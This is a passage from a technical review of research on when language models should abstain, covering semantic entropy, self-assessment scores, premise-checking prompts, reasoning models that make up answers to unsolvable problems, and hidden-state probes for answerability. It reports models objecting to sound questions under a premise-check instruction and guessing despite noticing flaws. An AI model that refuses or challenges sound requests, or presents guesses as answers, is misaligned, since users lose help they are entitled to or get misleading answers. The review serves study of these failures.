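When a question has one right answer, the error is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. If the model's answers are scattered, no answer has a high probability, including the right one. In the Tartu example, no year has a probability above 0.4, so the error is at least −log 0.4, or 0.92.

When the answers agree, the guarantee is weaker, because the model could be consistently right or consistently wrong. But a model with a low average error can't often be confidently wrong. Suppose the average error is 0.3 and, on half of all questions, the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.95. Whenever that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the error is at least 3.0. So at most 20% of the confident answers can be wrong (0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 3.0)).

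A low average error, like good calibration, gives little assurance that a model will do well on a rare kind of question. If 5% of questions had false premises and the model always gave a probability of 0.05 to correcting the premise, these questions would add only 0.15 to the average error.

When a question has several right answers, entropy can rank models in the wrong order, as the *Frozen* question shows. Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution by counting how often each fact appears in Wikipedia, and got 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. A model with exactly these probabilities has an error of zero but an entropy of 0.63. A model that gives Elsa 0.99 has a much lower entropy, 0.06, even though its error is 0.89.

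No other score computed from the model's answer probabilities can reliably avoid this, because the same probabilities can have very different errors. For any distribution the model gives over *K* answers, the error is zero if the true distribution matches it. If the true distribution instead puts all its probability on the model's least likely answer, the error is at least log *K*, because the model gives that answer a probability of at most 1/*K*.

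Tomov and colleagues tested three open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after instruction tuning. They measured how often an uncertainty score was higher for whichever of two questions had the larger error, which can be read like an AUROC. The ensemble score in the table measures how much three different models disagree.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
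| TriviaQA (one right answer) | 0.73–0.91 | 0.85–0.87 |
| AmbigQA* (ambiguous questions) | 0.57–0.67 | 0.58–0.60 |
| MAQA* (several right answers) | 0.52–0.59 | 0.50–0.51 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many scores tended to indicate more confidence in wrong answers than in correct ones. *MAQA* (2024), an earlier study of the original datasets, also found that AUROCs fell more on questions with several right answers than on those with ambiguous wording.

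Semantic entropy may still distinguish right answers from wrong ones on such questions, despite these results. A model that always says Elsa is always right, but it counts as having a large error here because its probabilities don't match the frequencies in Wikipedia. More relevant to abstention, a threshold will withhold good answers from a model that correctly spreads its probability over several of them. The results also don't apply directly to the question about the dog's dose, because Tomov and colleagues set aside ambiguity that the user could resolve by adding information.

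### Repeated sampling on invented entities

Agnimo and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 2,000 questions about things that don't exist. The three older chat models they used accepted the premise that these things exist in 83% to 96% of replies. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models for this task and for short factual questions.

| Score | Short factual questions | Invented entities |
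|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Number of tokens in the reply | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Every question in the second task is about an invented entity, so the AUROC for that task measures how well a score separates replies that accept the premise from replies that reject it. This shows whether a threshold on the score would withhold the fabricated answers and keep the refusals, but not whether the score can distinguish invented entities from real ones.

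Semantic entropy did worse than sequence likelihood, which needs only one answer. It also did worse on the other two tasks, long encyclopedic answers (0.54 against 0.56) and answers based on supplied documents (0.42 against 0.64). Semantic entropy may work poorly on long answers because two long answers rarely imply each other in every detail, so nearly every sample ends up in its own group.

Much of the success of sequence likelihood on invented entities may come from reply length. Counting tokens did slightly better, with longer replies more likely to accept the premise. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, fell below 0.5. A detector that relies on refusals being short could fail on a newer model that explains at length why a premise is false.

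Claim-conditioned probability had the highest average on invented entities. It also takes meaning into account, but needs only one answer. At each token, it takes the model's ten most probable choices and drops those that neither match nor contradict the meaning of the chosen one. It then computes the share of the remaining probability that belongs to choices with the same meaning, and multiplies these shares over the whole answer. Uncertainty between synonyms therefore lowers the score less than uncertainty between, say, 1632 and 1802. The method would still miss the error about Zuckerberg if every digit of 1998 were highly probable.

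### P(IK) and P(True)

A model that has answered a question badly may still be able to recognize the problem when asked about its answer directly. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied two kinds of self-assessment in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, before answering, of the probability that it can answer a question correctly. P(True) is the probability it gives to "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true.

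The developer would first ask the model whether it can correctly answer "When did Zuckerberg start Google?" and record the probability of yes. For P(True), the model would write "1998", and the developer would ask whether that answer is true. Different wordings don't split the probability in either score, because the reply is a single word. P(True) could still be misleading, since Google did start in 1998.

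Chen and colleagues argue that P(True) has the same limitation as sampling, because it only measures how well an answer fits what the model already believes. It could still be useful when a model fails to use what it knows. For example, a model may know that Page and Brin founded Google and still answer "1998" when asked who founded it. Asking the model separately whether that answer is true could bring out the knowledge.

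On SelfAware, Wagner found that P(IK) separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the three Qwen models. Answer confidence had reached only 0.56 for Gemma.

Gemma's average P(IK) was 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones. It answered only 28% of the answerable questions correctly, so 0.77 was far too high. The score evidently depended more on the kind of question than on whether Gemma could answer correctly. The score's AUROC was also about the same as the 0.87 of Wagner's word-only classifier, so Gemma may have been detecting philosophical topics rather than determining whether each question had an answer.

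Wagner repeated the test on the Reddit questions in CREPE and also asked the model directly whether each question's assumptions were sound.

| Model | P(IK) | P(True) | Premise check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

P(True) did little better than answer confidence. The premise check was usually the best of the three, but even its highest AUROC was only 0.08 above that of the word-only classifier. The models also rated nearly all premises as sound. Qwen2.5 7B gave an average probability of soundness of 0.93 for sound premises and 0.84 for false ones. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore accept most false premises, and a threshold between the two averages would still misclassify many premises.

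P(True) also performed poorly in Agnimo and colleagues' tests, with an average AUROC of 0.50 on short factual questions and 0.42 on invented entities. All these models are small or old. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Kadavath's team found that self-assessed probabilities become better calibrated as models grow, and Wagner also says that larger models may assess themselves better. But better calibration does not necessarily help with questions that contain false premises.

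### Telling the model to check premises

A developer can also instruct the model to check a question's premise before answering. Wagner told two models to point out any false assumption briefly instead of answering, and gave each 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE. Llama 3.1 8B challenged 74% of the false premises, up from no explicit challenges under ordinary instructions. But it also challenged 57% of the sound questions, in one case falsely stating that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". Qwen2.5 7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

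The instruction made the models more likely to object but little or no better at judging when to. On a forum where a quarter of the questions have a false premise, Llama would object to about 61 of every 100 questions, and fewer than a third of those objections would be warranted.

A model can object to a question with a false premise but identify the wrong problem. Wagner had another model compare the objections with CREPE's reference corrections. By this check, Llama gave a correct objection to 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen to 61%. The true rates could be higher, because the check sometimes rejected a correct objection that was worded differently.

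### Reasoning models on AbstentionBench

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives them a chance to notice a missing fact or a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether they do so with AbstentionBench, which contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Its six categories are questions with no known answer, false premises, answers that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing facts in the context, and unclear intentions.

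Three of the datasets consist of existing mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. A problem about the cost of several items might be reduced to "How much did she spend in total?" A model should ask for the missing prices or say that it can't answer.

The clearest test compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions that called for abstention. They did worse even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of their reasoning training. The s1.1 model gave more correct answers to answerable problems but often made up the missing facts in unanswerable ones.

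Longer reasoning didn't improve s1.1's abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off its reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more tokens, accuracy on answerable problems rose, but abstention stayed about the same on one of the altered datasets and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems.

Another experiment suggests that the reward used in training affects abstention. The Tülu 3 models are public at each stage of training after pretraining. Their abstention generally improved during training on example replies and then on people's preferences, although it got worse on questions with missing context. Abstention then fell in the last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. Unlike their benchmark survey, this evidence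 comes from actual training.

The evidence that reasoning generally harms abstention is still limited. The 24% figure comes from two pairs of open models. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, beat GPT-4o on two false-premise datasets but not overall, and changing its reasoning effort had mixed effects. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model as their judge and checked its accuracy only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

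The drop may also be avoidable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, reports in its title that a different reward can improve abstention. The effect of reasoning therefore probably depends on how developers train the model, so these figures for models from 2025 or earlier may not hold for current ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention for both reasoning and ordinary models, with no significant loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). This is more encouraging than Wagner's result, where most objections on a realistic mix of questions would be unwarranted. But Kirichenko and colleagues used mostly larger models and many kinds of question, some of them much easier to recognize as unanswerable than a Reddit question containing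 an honest mistake. They don't regard the prompt as a fundamental solution.

### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

Reasoning models often express doubt in their intermediate steps and then give a definite answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave the judge these steps, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but more of them were on questions the model should have answered.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting key information. One problem is to find (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 − 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3), with no definition of the operation ⊗. The models were instructed to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The table shows results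 for three of the models on 284 such problems.

| Model | Abstained | Made up an answer | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

In most of the failures, the model kept reconsidering the problem until it reached its token limit (last column), often after writing that information was missing. This wastes compute and keeps the user waiting, but it doesn't mislead them with a false answer.

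To find out whether the models had noticed the flaw, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. When interrupted, a model could correctly abstain on more than half of the problems where it would otherwise have run out of tokens, and on a notable share of those where it later made up an answer. Since a model might say "I don't know" by chance, they also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason.

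Asking for that explanation reveals that the problem has a flaw, so a correct reply doesn't prove that the model had already found it. Frequent interruptions also give the model many chances to abstain. A model that said "I don't know" at random 10% of the time would say it at least once in ten interruptions on 65% of problems. A later test on solvable problems, described below, provides better evidence. Acting on the first "I don't know" reduced accuracy only slightly in that test, so the models must have said it much more often when a problem was flawed.

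Liu and colleagues suggest that the models detect the flaw but are not confident enough to abstain. They measured confidence in the reply "I don't know" as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This confidence was lower on problems where the model eventually failed to abstain than on problems where it abstained. The measure covers only cases where the model wrote "I don't know", so it is not the probability of abstaining. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote "I don't know" on 30% of problems at one stage of its reasoning, with an average confidence of 80% in those replies.

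### Interrupting the reasoning

Liu and colleagues monitored the model's reasoning to turn these signs of doubt into abstentions. When the reasoning suggested that a problem was unanswerable, they ended it early and added an instruction that forbade guessing and told the model to reply "I don't know" if anything it needed was missing. In the example above, the instruction raised the share of "I don't know" replies from 30% to 78%, while confidence in those replies rose only from 80% to 87%.

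The study compared four ways of deciding when to intervene. Three use only what the model writes when asked for an intermediate answer. The fourth, discussed in the next section, uses a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states. The table shows how often each model then abstained on the unsolvable problems.

| When to step in | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
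| Never | 16.9% | 21.1% | 47.2% |
| After a confident "I don't know" | 37.0% | 31.2% | 64.3% |
| After three in a row | 47.9% | 35.7% | 61.6% |
| After the first "I don't know" | 53.1% | 41.6% | 67.3% |
| When the hidden states suggest a flaw | 60.9% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

Stepping in after the first "I don't know" lowered accuracy on solvable problems by one to four points. With the hidden-state classifier, accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 points in any of the five models, and 84% to 88% of the abstentions came with the right reason.

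The added instruction, which permits the model to abstain, mattered as much as the timing. When Liu and colleagues ended the reasoning early without it, the models made up more answers than when left alone. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of made-up answers rose from 25% to 35%. Stopping early keeps a model from reconsidering endlessly, but without permission to abstain, it may just guess sooner. Two existing methods that stop the reasoning once intermediate answers become consistent or confident also increased made-up answers.

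## Do a model's hidden states show that a question has no answer?

The trigger that produced the most abstentions on those unsolvable problems was a small classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, and in a model with 8 billion parameters each list usually has about 4,000 entries. The output layer turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. Those probabilities mostly reflect which answer the model is most likely to give, so the hidden states could contain information about whether a question has an answer even if that information barely affects the answer's score.

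### How a probe works

A probe tests for this information. Researchers collect questions labeled answerable or unanswerable, run the model on each one, and save the hidden state *h* at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. Logistic regression then looks for weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring the following probability as close as possible to the labels:

$$P(\text{unanswerable} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

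The model itself doesn't change, and the researchers test the probe on questions they left out of its training.

A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of *N* answerable questions from the average of *M* unanswerable ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j^{\text{unans}} - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{\text{ans}}$$

A new question's score is the dot product of its hidden state with the unit vector in this difference-of-means direction. A score above a threshold marks the question as unanswerable.

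The difference of means gives a feature more weight the further apart the two groups' averages are. Logistic regression also favors features that vary little within each group. In the invented example below, each hidden state has only two features, which are independent and normally distributed.

| Feature | Gap between averages | Standard deviation in each group | Difference-of-means weight | Logistic regression weight |
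|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| A quirk of this dataset | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 16 |

On this dataset, logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.999 and the difference of means has 0.93. If the quirk is unrelated to answerability in a second dataset and has a standard deviation of 1 there, the AUROC of logistic regression falls to 0.57, while the difference of means still reaches 0.92. The probe that does better on the dataset it was fitted to can therefore do worse on another.

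### Answers missing from a passage

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes on three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters to detect whether a question could be answered from the passage supplied with it. SQuAD 2.0, one of their three datasets, already contains unanswerable questions. For the other two, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, they made questions unanswerable by replacing a paragraph that held the answer with a similar one. They trained each probe on 800 questions, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the model's reply.

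The table gives results for Flan-T5, the smallest of the three models. F1 here combines precision and recall in identifying unanswerable questions. The last row is calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

| Method | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Model's replies, prompt says a question may be unanswerable | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
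| Probe, ordinary prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Calling every question unanswerable | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The score on Natural Questions rose from 5.7 to 85.6, but about 69% of those test questions had no answer, so a system that refused every question would score only four points lower. The results on SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue are better evidence that both the probe and the prompt distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions. Mentioning unanswerable questions in the prompt lowered the quality of answers to answerable questions by an average of 8.3%.

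The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, with lower scores. As a baseline, Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on the first layer, and these scored between 15 and 48. But the first layer holds only the embedding of a single token, before the network has combined it with anything in the question, so this baseline can't rule out that the probes on later layers were detecting telltale words.

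*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) addresses this possibility by testing six newer open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. In its version of MuSiQue, every question appears twice, once with the paragraphs needed to answer it and once with one of them replaced. A classifier that used only the words had an AUROC of 0.48. The study also used mathematics problems paired with minimally edited versions that can't be solved. Across the mathematics and passage datasets, the AUROC of probes of the hidden states was 0.44 to 0.72 higher than the word-only classifier's. Hidden states therefore contain information about whether a fact is missing, beyond what the individual words provide.

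### A direction that carries over to other datasets

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. It used the same three sources of questions plus RepLiQA, whose passages are about invented subjects, so a model can't answer from memory.

They computed a difference-of-means direction at every layer and at several token positions after the question. Their prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage had no answer. To choose among the directions, they added each one to the model's hidden states and measured how much it raised the probability of "un", the first token of that reply. The directions with the largest effect came from layers near the middle of the network.

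The chosen direction detected 84% of unanswerable questions for Llama and 82% for Gemma on the dataset it came from, slightly fewer than a logistic regression probe (87% and 86%). On the other datasets, the probe's rate fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by only 7.4%, although the probe carried over better than the direction to MuSiQue. Reliance on quirks of the training data, as in the two-feature example, would explain the probe's larger average drop, but Lavi and colleagues did not test this.

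The threshold was harder to transfer than the direction. When the researchers used labeled questions from each new dataset to choose a new threshold, the transferred direction performed within 2.6% of one computed from that dataset. A developer who doesn't know what kind of unanswerable questions users will ask doesn't have those labels.

Some of the probe's apparent errors came from flaws in the dataset. The researchers checked 100 misclassified questions by hand and found that 26 had the wrong label, while others had unclear grammar or lacked context. They attributed 53 of the errors to the direction itself.

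With new thresholds, the directions from passage datasets also reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware, whose questions come without passages. On CREPE's false premises, they reached only 59 to 62.

### What remains without surface cues

Wagner trained probes on SelfAware and CREPE using the same five models and questions as in his tests of answer confidence. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models.

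| Method | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Question's words alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference of means on hidden states | — | 0.74–0.78 |
| Logistic regression trained on SelfAware | — | 0.65–0.70 |

The near-perfect SelfAware result is weak evidence that hidden states represent answerability, because a classifier can achieve most of that performance from the questions' words alone. The 0.87 score may even understate how well words predict the label, since a word-only classifier trained on more questions reached 0.94 on the same benchmark in the study by Kamiński and colleagues. Hidden states also represent a question's topic and style better than a list of words does, so a probe could do well by recognizing philosophical questions.

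CREPE gives a better estimate of what remains. Suppose that the probe's score adds together evidence from the words and independent evidence from elsewhere, and that both are normally distributed with equal spread for the two kinds of question. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the AUROC of the other evidence alone follows from

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{rest}})^2 = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{probe}})^2 - \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{words}})^2$$

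The words score 0.59 and the difference of means scores 0.74 to 0.78, so the remainder is 0.73 to 0.77. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that word cues account for little of the probe's success on CREPE.

The transfer result in the last row supports this. The probe trained on SelfAware did almost as well on CREPE as the logistic probe trained on CREPE, even though vocabulary typical of philosophical questions shouldn't help with Reddit questions about physics and hard disks. Some of what the probes detect therefore seems common to both datasets.

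A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 is still too weak to use alone. Under the same normal assumptions, a threshold that catches half of the false premises also flags about 17% of sound questions. If a quarter of the questions have a false premise, roughly half of the flagged questions would be sound.

Wagner also tested transfer between SelfAware and the questions about invented countries, using only Gemma 2 2B. A probe trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of 0.76 on the country questions, and the reverse transfer had 0.64. Answer confidence had reached 0.90 on the country questions, so a probe isn't always the better signal, even for questions with no answer.

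Wagner found that the answerability score is high for both correct and wrong answers. The training labels could also have produced this result, because they put correct and wrong answers in the same group. To check, he retrained the probes without the questions that the model had answered wrongly. The new probes still scored those questions as answerable, separating them from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98. They separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. This makes it less likely that the probes were just detecting questions the model found difficult, although the SelfAware questions still had their surface cues.

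### Probes under distribution shift

A probe is a classifier with its own training distribution, so it can also fail on unfamiliar questions. Kamiński and colleagues applied each probe to other datasets without adjusting it. The ranges below cover their six models, except in the last row.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a missing fact | Another such dataset | 0.77–0.97 |
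| Passages without the answer | Another such dataset | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics or SQuAD 2.0 | The other of the two | 0.38–0.94 |
| SelfAware | Mathematics with a missing fact | 0.46–0.57 |
| Single questions | Conversations with details still missing | 0.20–0.55 |

Probes transferred well when the same kind of information was missing. How well they transferred between mathematics and passages depended on the model and the layer. Choosing a different layer raised the lowest AUROC for this pair from 0.38 to 0.66.

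Probes trained on SelfAware may fail on mathematics because models represent "nobody knows" differently from "the problem leaves something out", or because the probes learned SelfAware's vocabulary. To test this, the researchers removed the part of each hidden state that they could predict from the question's words. The probes' AUROC then fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 on SelfAware, but on mathematics it rose above 0.65 in three of the six models and reached 0.80 in one. The researchers leave open which explanation is right.

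The last row comes from 423 artificial conversations in which a user reveals one detail of a task at a time. It covers three of the four models tested, at the middle and later layers where the probes had worked best on single questions. Most of these AUROCs are at or below chance. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, the probe indicated too early that the user had said enough, by one to two turns on average.

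Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of 0.93, but a classifier that used only the words reached 0.91, and position within the conversation did as well as the probes. The probes' high score is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states add anything. Probes on the first layers that were trained on single questions did carry over to conversations, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85, partly because of surface cues.

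Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes for detecting answerability in Gemma 2. The ordinary probes did better on the dataset they were trained on, and both methods gave inconsistent results on other datasets.

### Probes for wrong answers

Other researchers train probes to predict whether an answer will be correct. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, such probes, applied before the model had written anything, had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.64 on the two smallest models and 0.80 to 0.88 on the other three. Correctness is a different property from answerability, but how these probes perform under distribution shift is relevant because they use the same hidden states.

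Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained logistic probes on 16 datasets to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Most probes did little better than chance on other datasets, and their directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems did work on other sets, much as the answerability probes transferred when the missing information was of the same kind. Probes weren't consistently better on larger models.

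*No Answer Needed* (2025) reports more encouraging results. A direction found on trivia questions predicted correctness on other datasets better than the alternatives in the study, except on school mathematics problems. The study computed this direction from a difference of means, whereas Cohen and colleagues used logistic regression. This pattern fits the comparison by Lavi, Milo and Geva, but the two correctness studies also used different models and datasets, so the method may not explain the better results.

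A detector can get a high average score over several tasks by recognizing which task produced a text. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors for RAGTruth, a dataset of model outputs that human annotators checked for unsupported statements. Among Llama 2 7B's outputs, such statements appeared in 86% of texts written from structured data, 52% of answers to questions and 46% of summaries. A rule that flagged all texts written from structured data and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, while three published detectors scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

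When Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. The structured-data task could be identified perfectly from the hidden states, so a detector could learn to recognize the task instead of the errors. Image detectors that react to a photograph's style have the same weakness.

### Treating each token as a classification

A developer can avoid training a probe by adapting an OOD detector designed for classifiers. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) describes several obstacles to this. Closed models don't expose their hidden states. Researchers can't easily train a language model on one dataset and treat another as unfamiliar, as they do with image classifiers. The same question can also produce both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't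 clearly belong to either group.

A language model's output layer is a classifier with one class per token. Each token *c* has a weight vector $w_c$, and its logit $\ell_c$ is the dot product of $w_c$ with the final hidden state *z*, plus a constant in some models. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by adapting two scores from image classification, computing them at every token, and averaging them over the answer.

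The first score, NCI, measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the weight vector of the most probable token, ĉ:

$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{w_{\hat c} \cdot (z - \mu)}{\|z - \mu\|}$$

Here *μ* is the average hidden state in the training data. The second score, fDBD, estimates how far the hidden state would have to move before another token became the most probable. It averages this distance over a set *K* of the *k* most likely alternatives:

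$$s_{\text{fDBD}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{c \in K} \frac{\ell_{\hat c} - \ell_c}{\|w_{\hat c} - w_c\| \, \|z - \mu\|}$$

A high value of either score indicates confidence. Both scores depend on the logits and the length of the hidden state, whereas softmax depends only on the logits. Suppose *μ* is zero, the top token has a logit of 10, and the only other likely token has a logit of 8. Softmax gives the top token a probability of 0.88 regardless of the hidden state's length. If the two tokens' weight vectors are 1 apart, a hidden state of length 20 has an NCI of 0.5 and an fDBD of 0.1. Doubling the length to 40 halves both scores.

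The true *μ* is unavailable, since developers rarely release their training data and it would be too large to process anyway. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replace it with the point where the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary vary least, which they calculate from the output layer alone:

$$\hat\mu = -(W^{\top} P W)^{\dagger} W^{\top} P b$$

The rows of *W* are the token weight vectors, *b* holds the constants added to the logits, *P* subtracts the average over the vocabulary, and † marks the pseudo-inverse. Llama 3.2 has no such constants, so the formula gives zero. On CSQA, a set of common-sense multiple-choice questions, NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with this stand-in for the average and 0.628 with an average taken from CSQA's own training questions. Relative Mahalanobis distance, covered earlier, used web pages for comparison in place of the missing training data.

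The table shows how well the scores separated right from wrong answers after the model had written out its reasoning. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 |
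| Qwen3 32B | Perplexity | 0.584 | 0.769 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3 32B | NCI | 0.645 | 0.758 | 0.603 |
| Qwen3 32B | fDBD | 0.657 | 0.806 | 0.654 |

fDBD beat perplexity in every comparison here, with almost no extra computing time. For the smaller model it also beat semantic entropy, which scored 0.606 to 0.647, though from only three samples per question. The AQuA figures are uncertain because the test had just 254 questions. The advantage can shrink on trivia questions, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long and averaging has little to work with.

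All of these questions had correct answers, so the results concern errors, not answerability. The closest test to false premises used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. On it, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.638 and NCI had 0.682. But a question with a false premise could produce a hidden state far from any boundary between tokens. If a model strongly links Google to 1998, its hidden state may line up well with each digit of that year, and both scores would be high.

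### Do models use what probes detect?

A probe can find information that has no effect on the model's reply. To test for an effect, Slobodkin and colleagues erased the information by changing Flan-UL2's hidden states just enough that no linear classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable SQuAD questions. The F1 score of the model's abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while the word-overlap score of its answers to answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8. The model was evidently using some of the erased information.

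The model could also have made more use of the information in its hidden states about whether a question has an answer. The researchers kept its three most probable replies and counted an abstention if any of them said the question was unanswerable. This raised the F1 score from 50.1 to 65.4 without any change to the model. After they erased that information from the hidden states, the same procedure scored only 32.7.

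Lavi and colleagues found that a strong push along their chosen direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. A strong push the opposite way cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, as expected, since the researchers had selected it for its effect on the word "unanswerable". The direction may partly represent the decision to abstain rather than the reason for abstaining. The gap between 19.4% and 2.0% suggests that the models also had information about answerability that the push didn't override.

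Telling Flan-T5 that a SQuAD question might be unanswerable from the passage more than doubled the F1 score of its replies but barely changed the probe's score, which was 89.9 without the instruction and 89.4 with it. The instruction seems to have changed how the model used information about answerability, not how much of that information its hidden states contained.

Reasoning models show a similar gap on mathematics problems. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems and concluded that the models underuse the solvability signal when making their final decisions. When Kamiński and colleagues repeated the probing with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.95 on two datasets. Without intervention, the model abstained on only 21% of unsolvable problems.

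For false premises, unlike missing facts, the signal in the hidden states is weak. Wagner's probes did better than the models' own premise checks, so here too the models didn't use all the available information, but even a model that used everything the probes detect would make many errors. One likely reason is that a model can detect a missing fact by comparing the question with its passage, whereas to detect a false premise it must recall the correct fact and recognize the conflict.

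A model's hidden states may not reveal some false answers. In controlled experiments, *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied false answers that models give because two things often occur together in their training data. The models gave these answers with high confidence, and probes detected them poorly. The problem persisted in larger models and after training to refuse. The link between Zuckerberg and successful technology companies could be such a correlation, in which case a probe might not detect the error either.

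## How well do abstention rules with more than one signal work?

An abstention rule can combine answer confidence with a second signal, such as a probe of the model's hidden states. This is clearly better in theory than a single threshold, but the gain in practice depends on the quality of the second signal, which is poor for questions with false premises.

### The best possible rule for a classifier

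Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best abstention rule for a classifier that receives both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They assign a penalty to each of three mistakes: $c_{\text{in}}$ for rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting an unfamiliar one, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ for accepting but mislabeling a familiar input.

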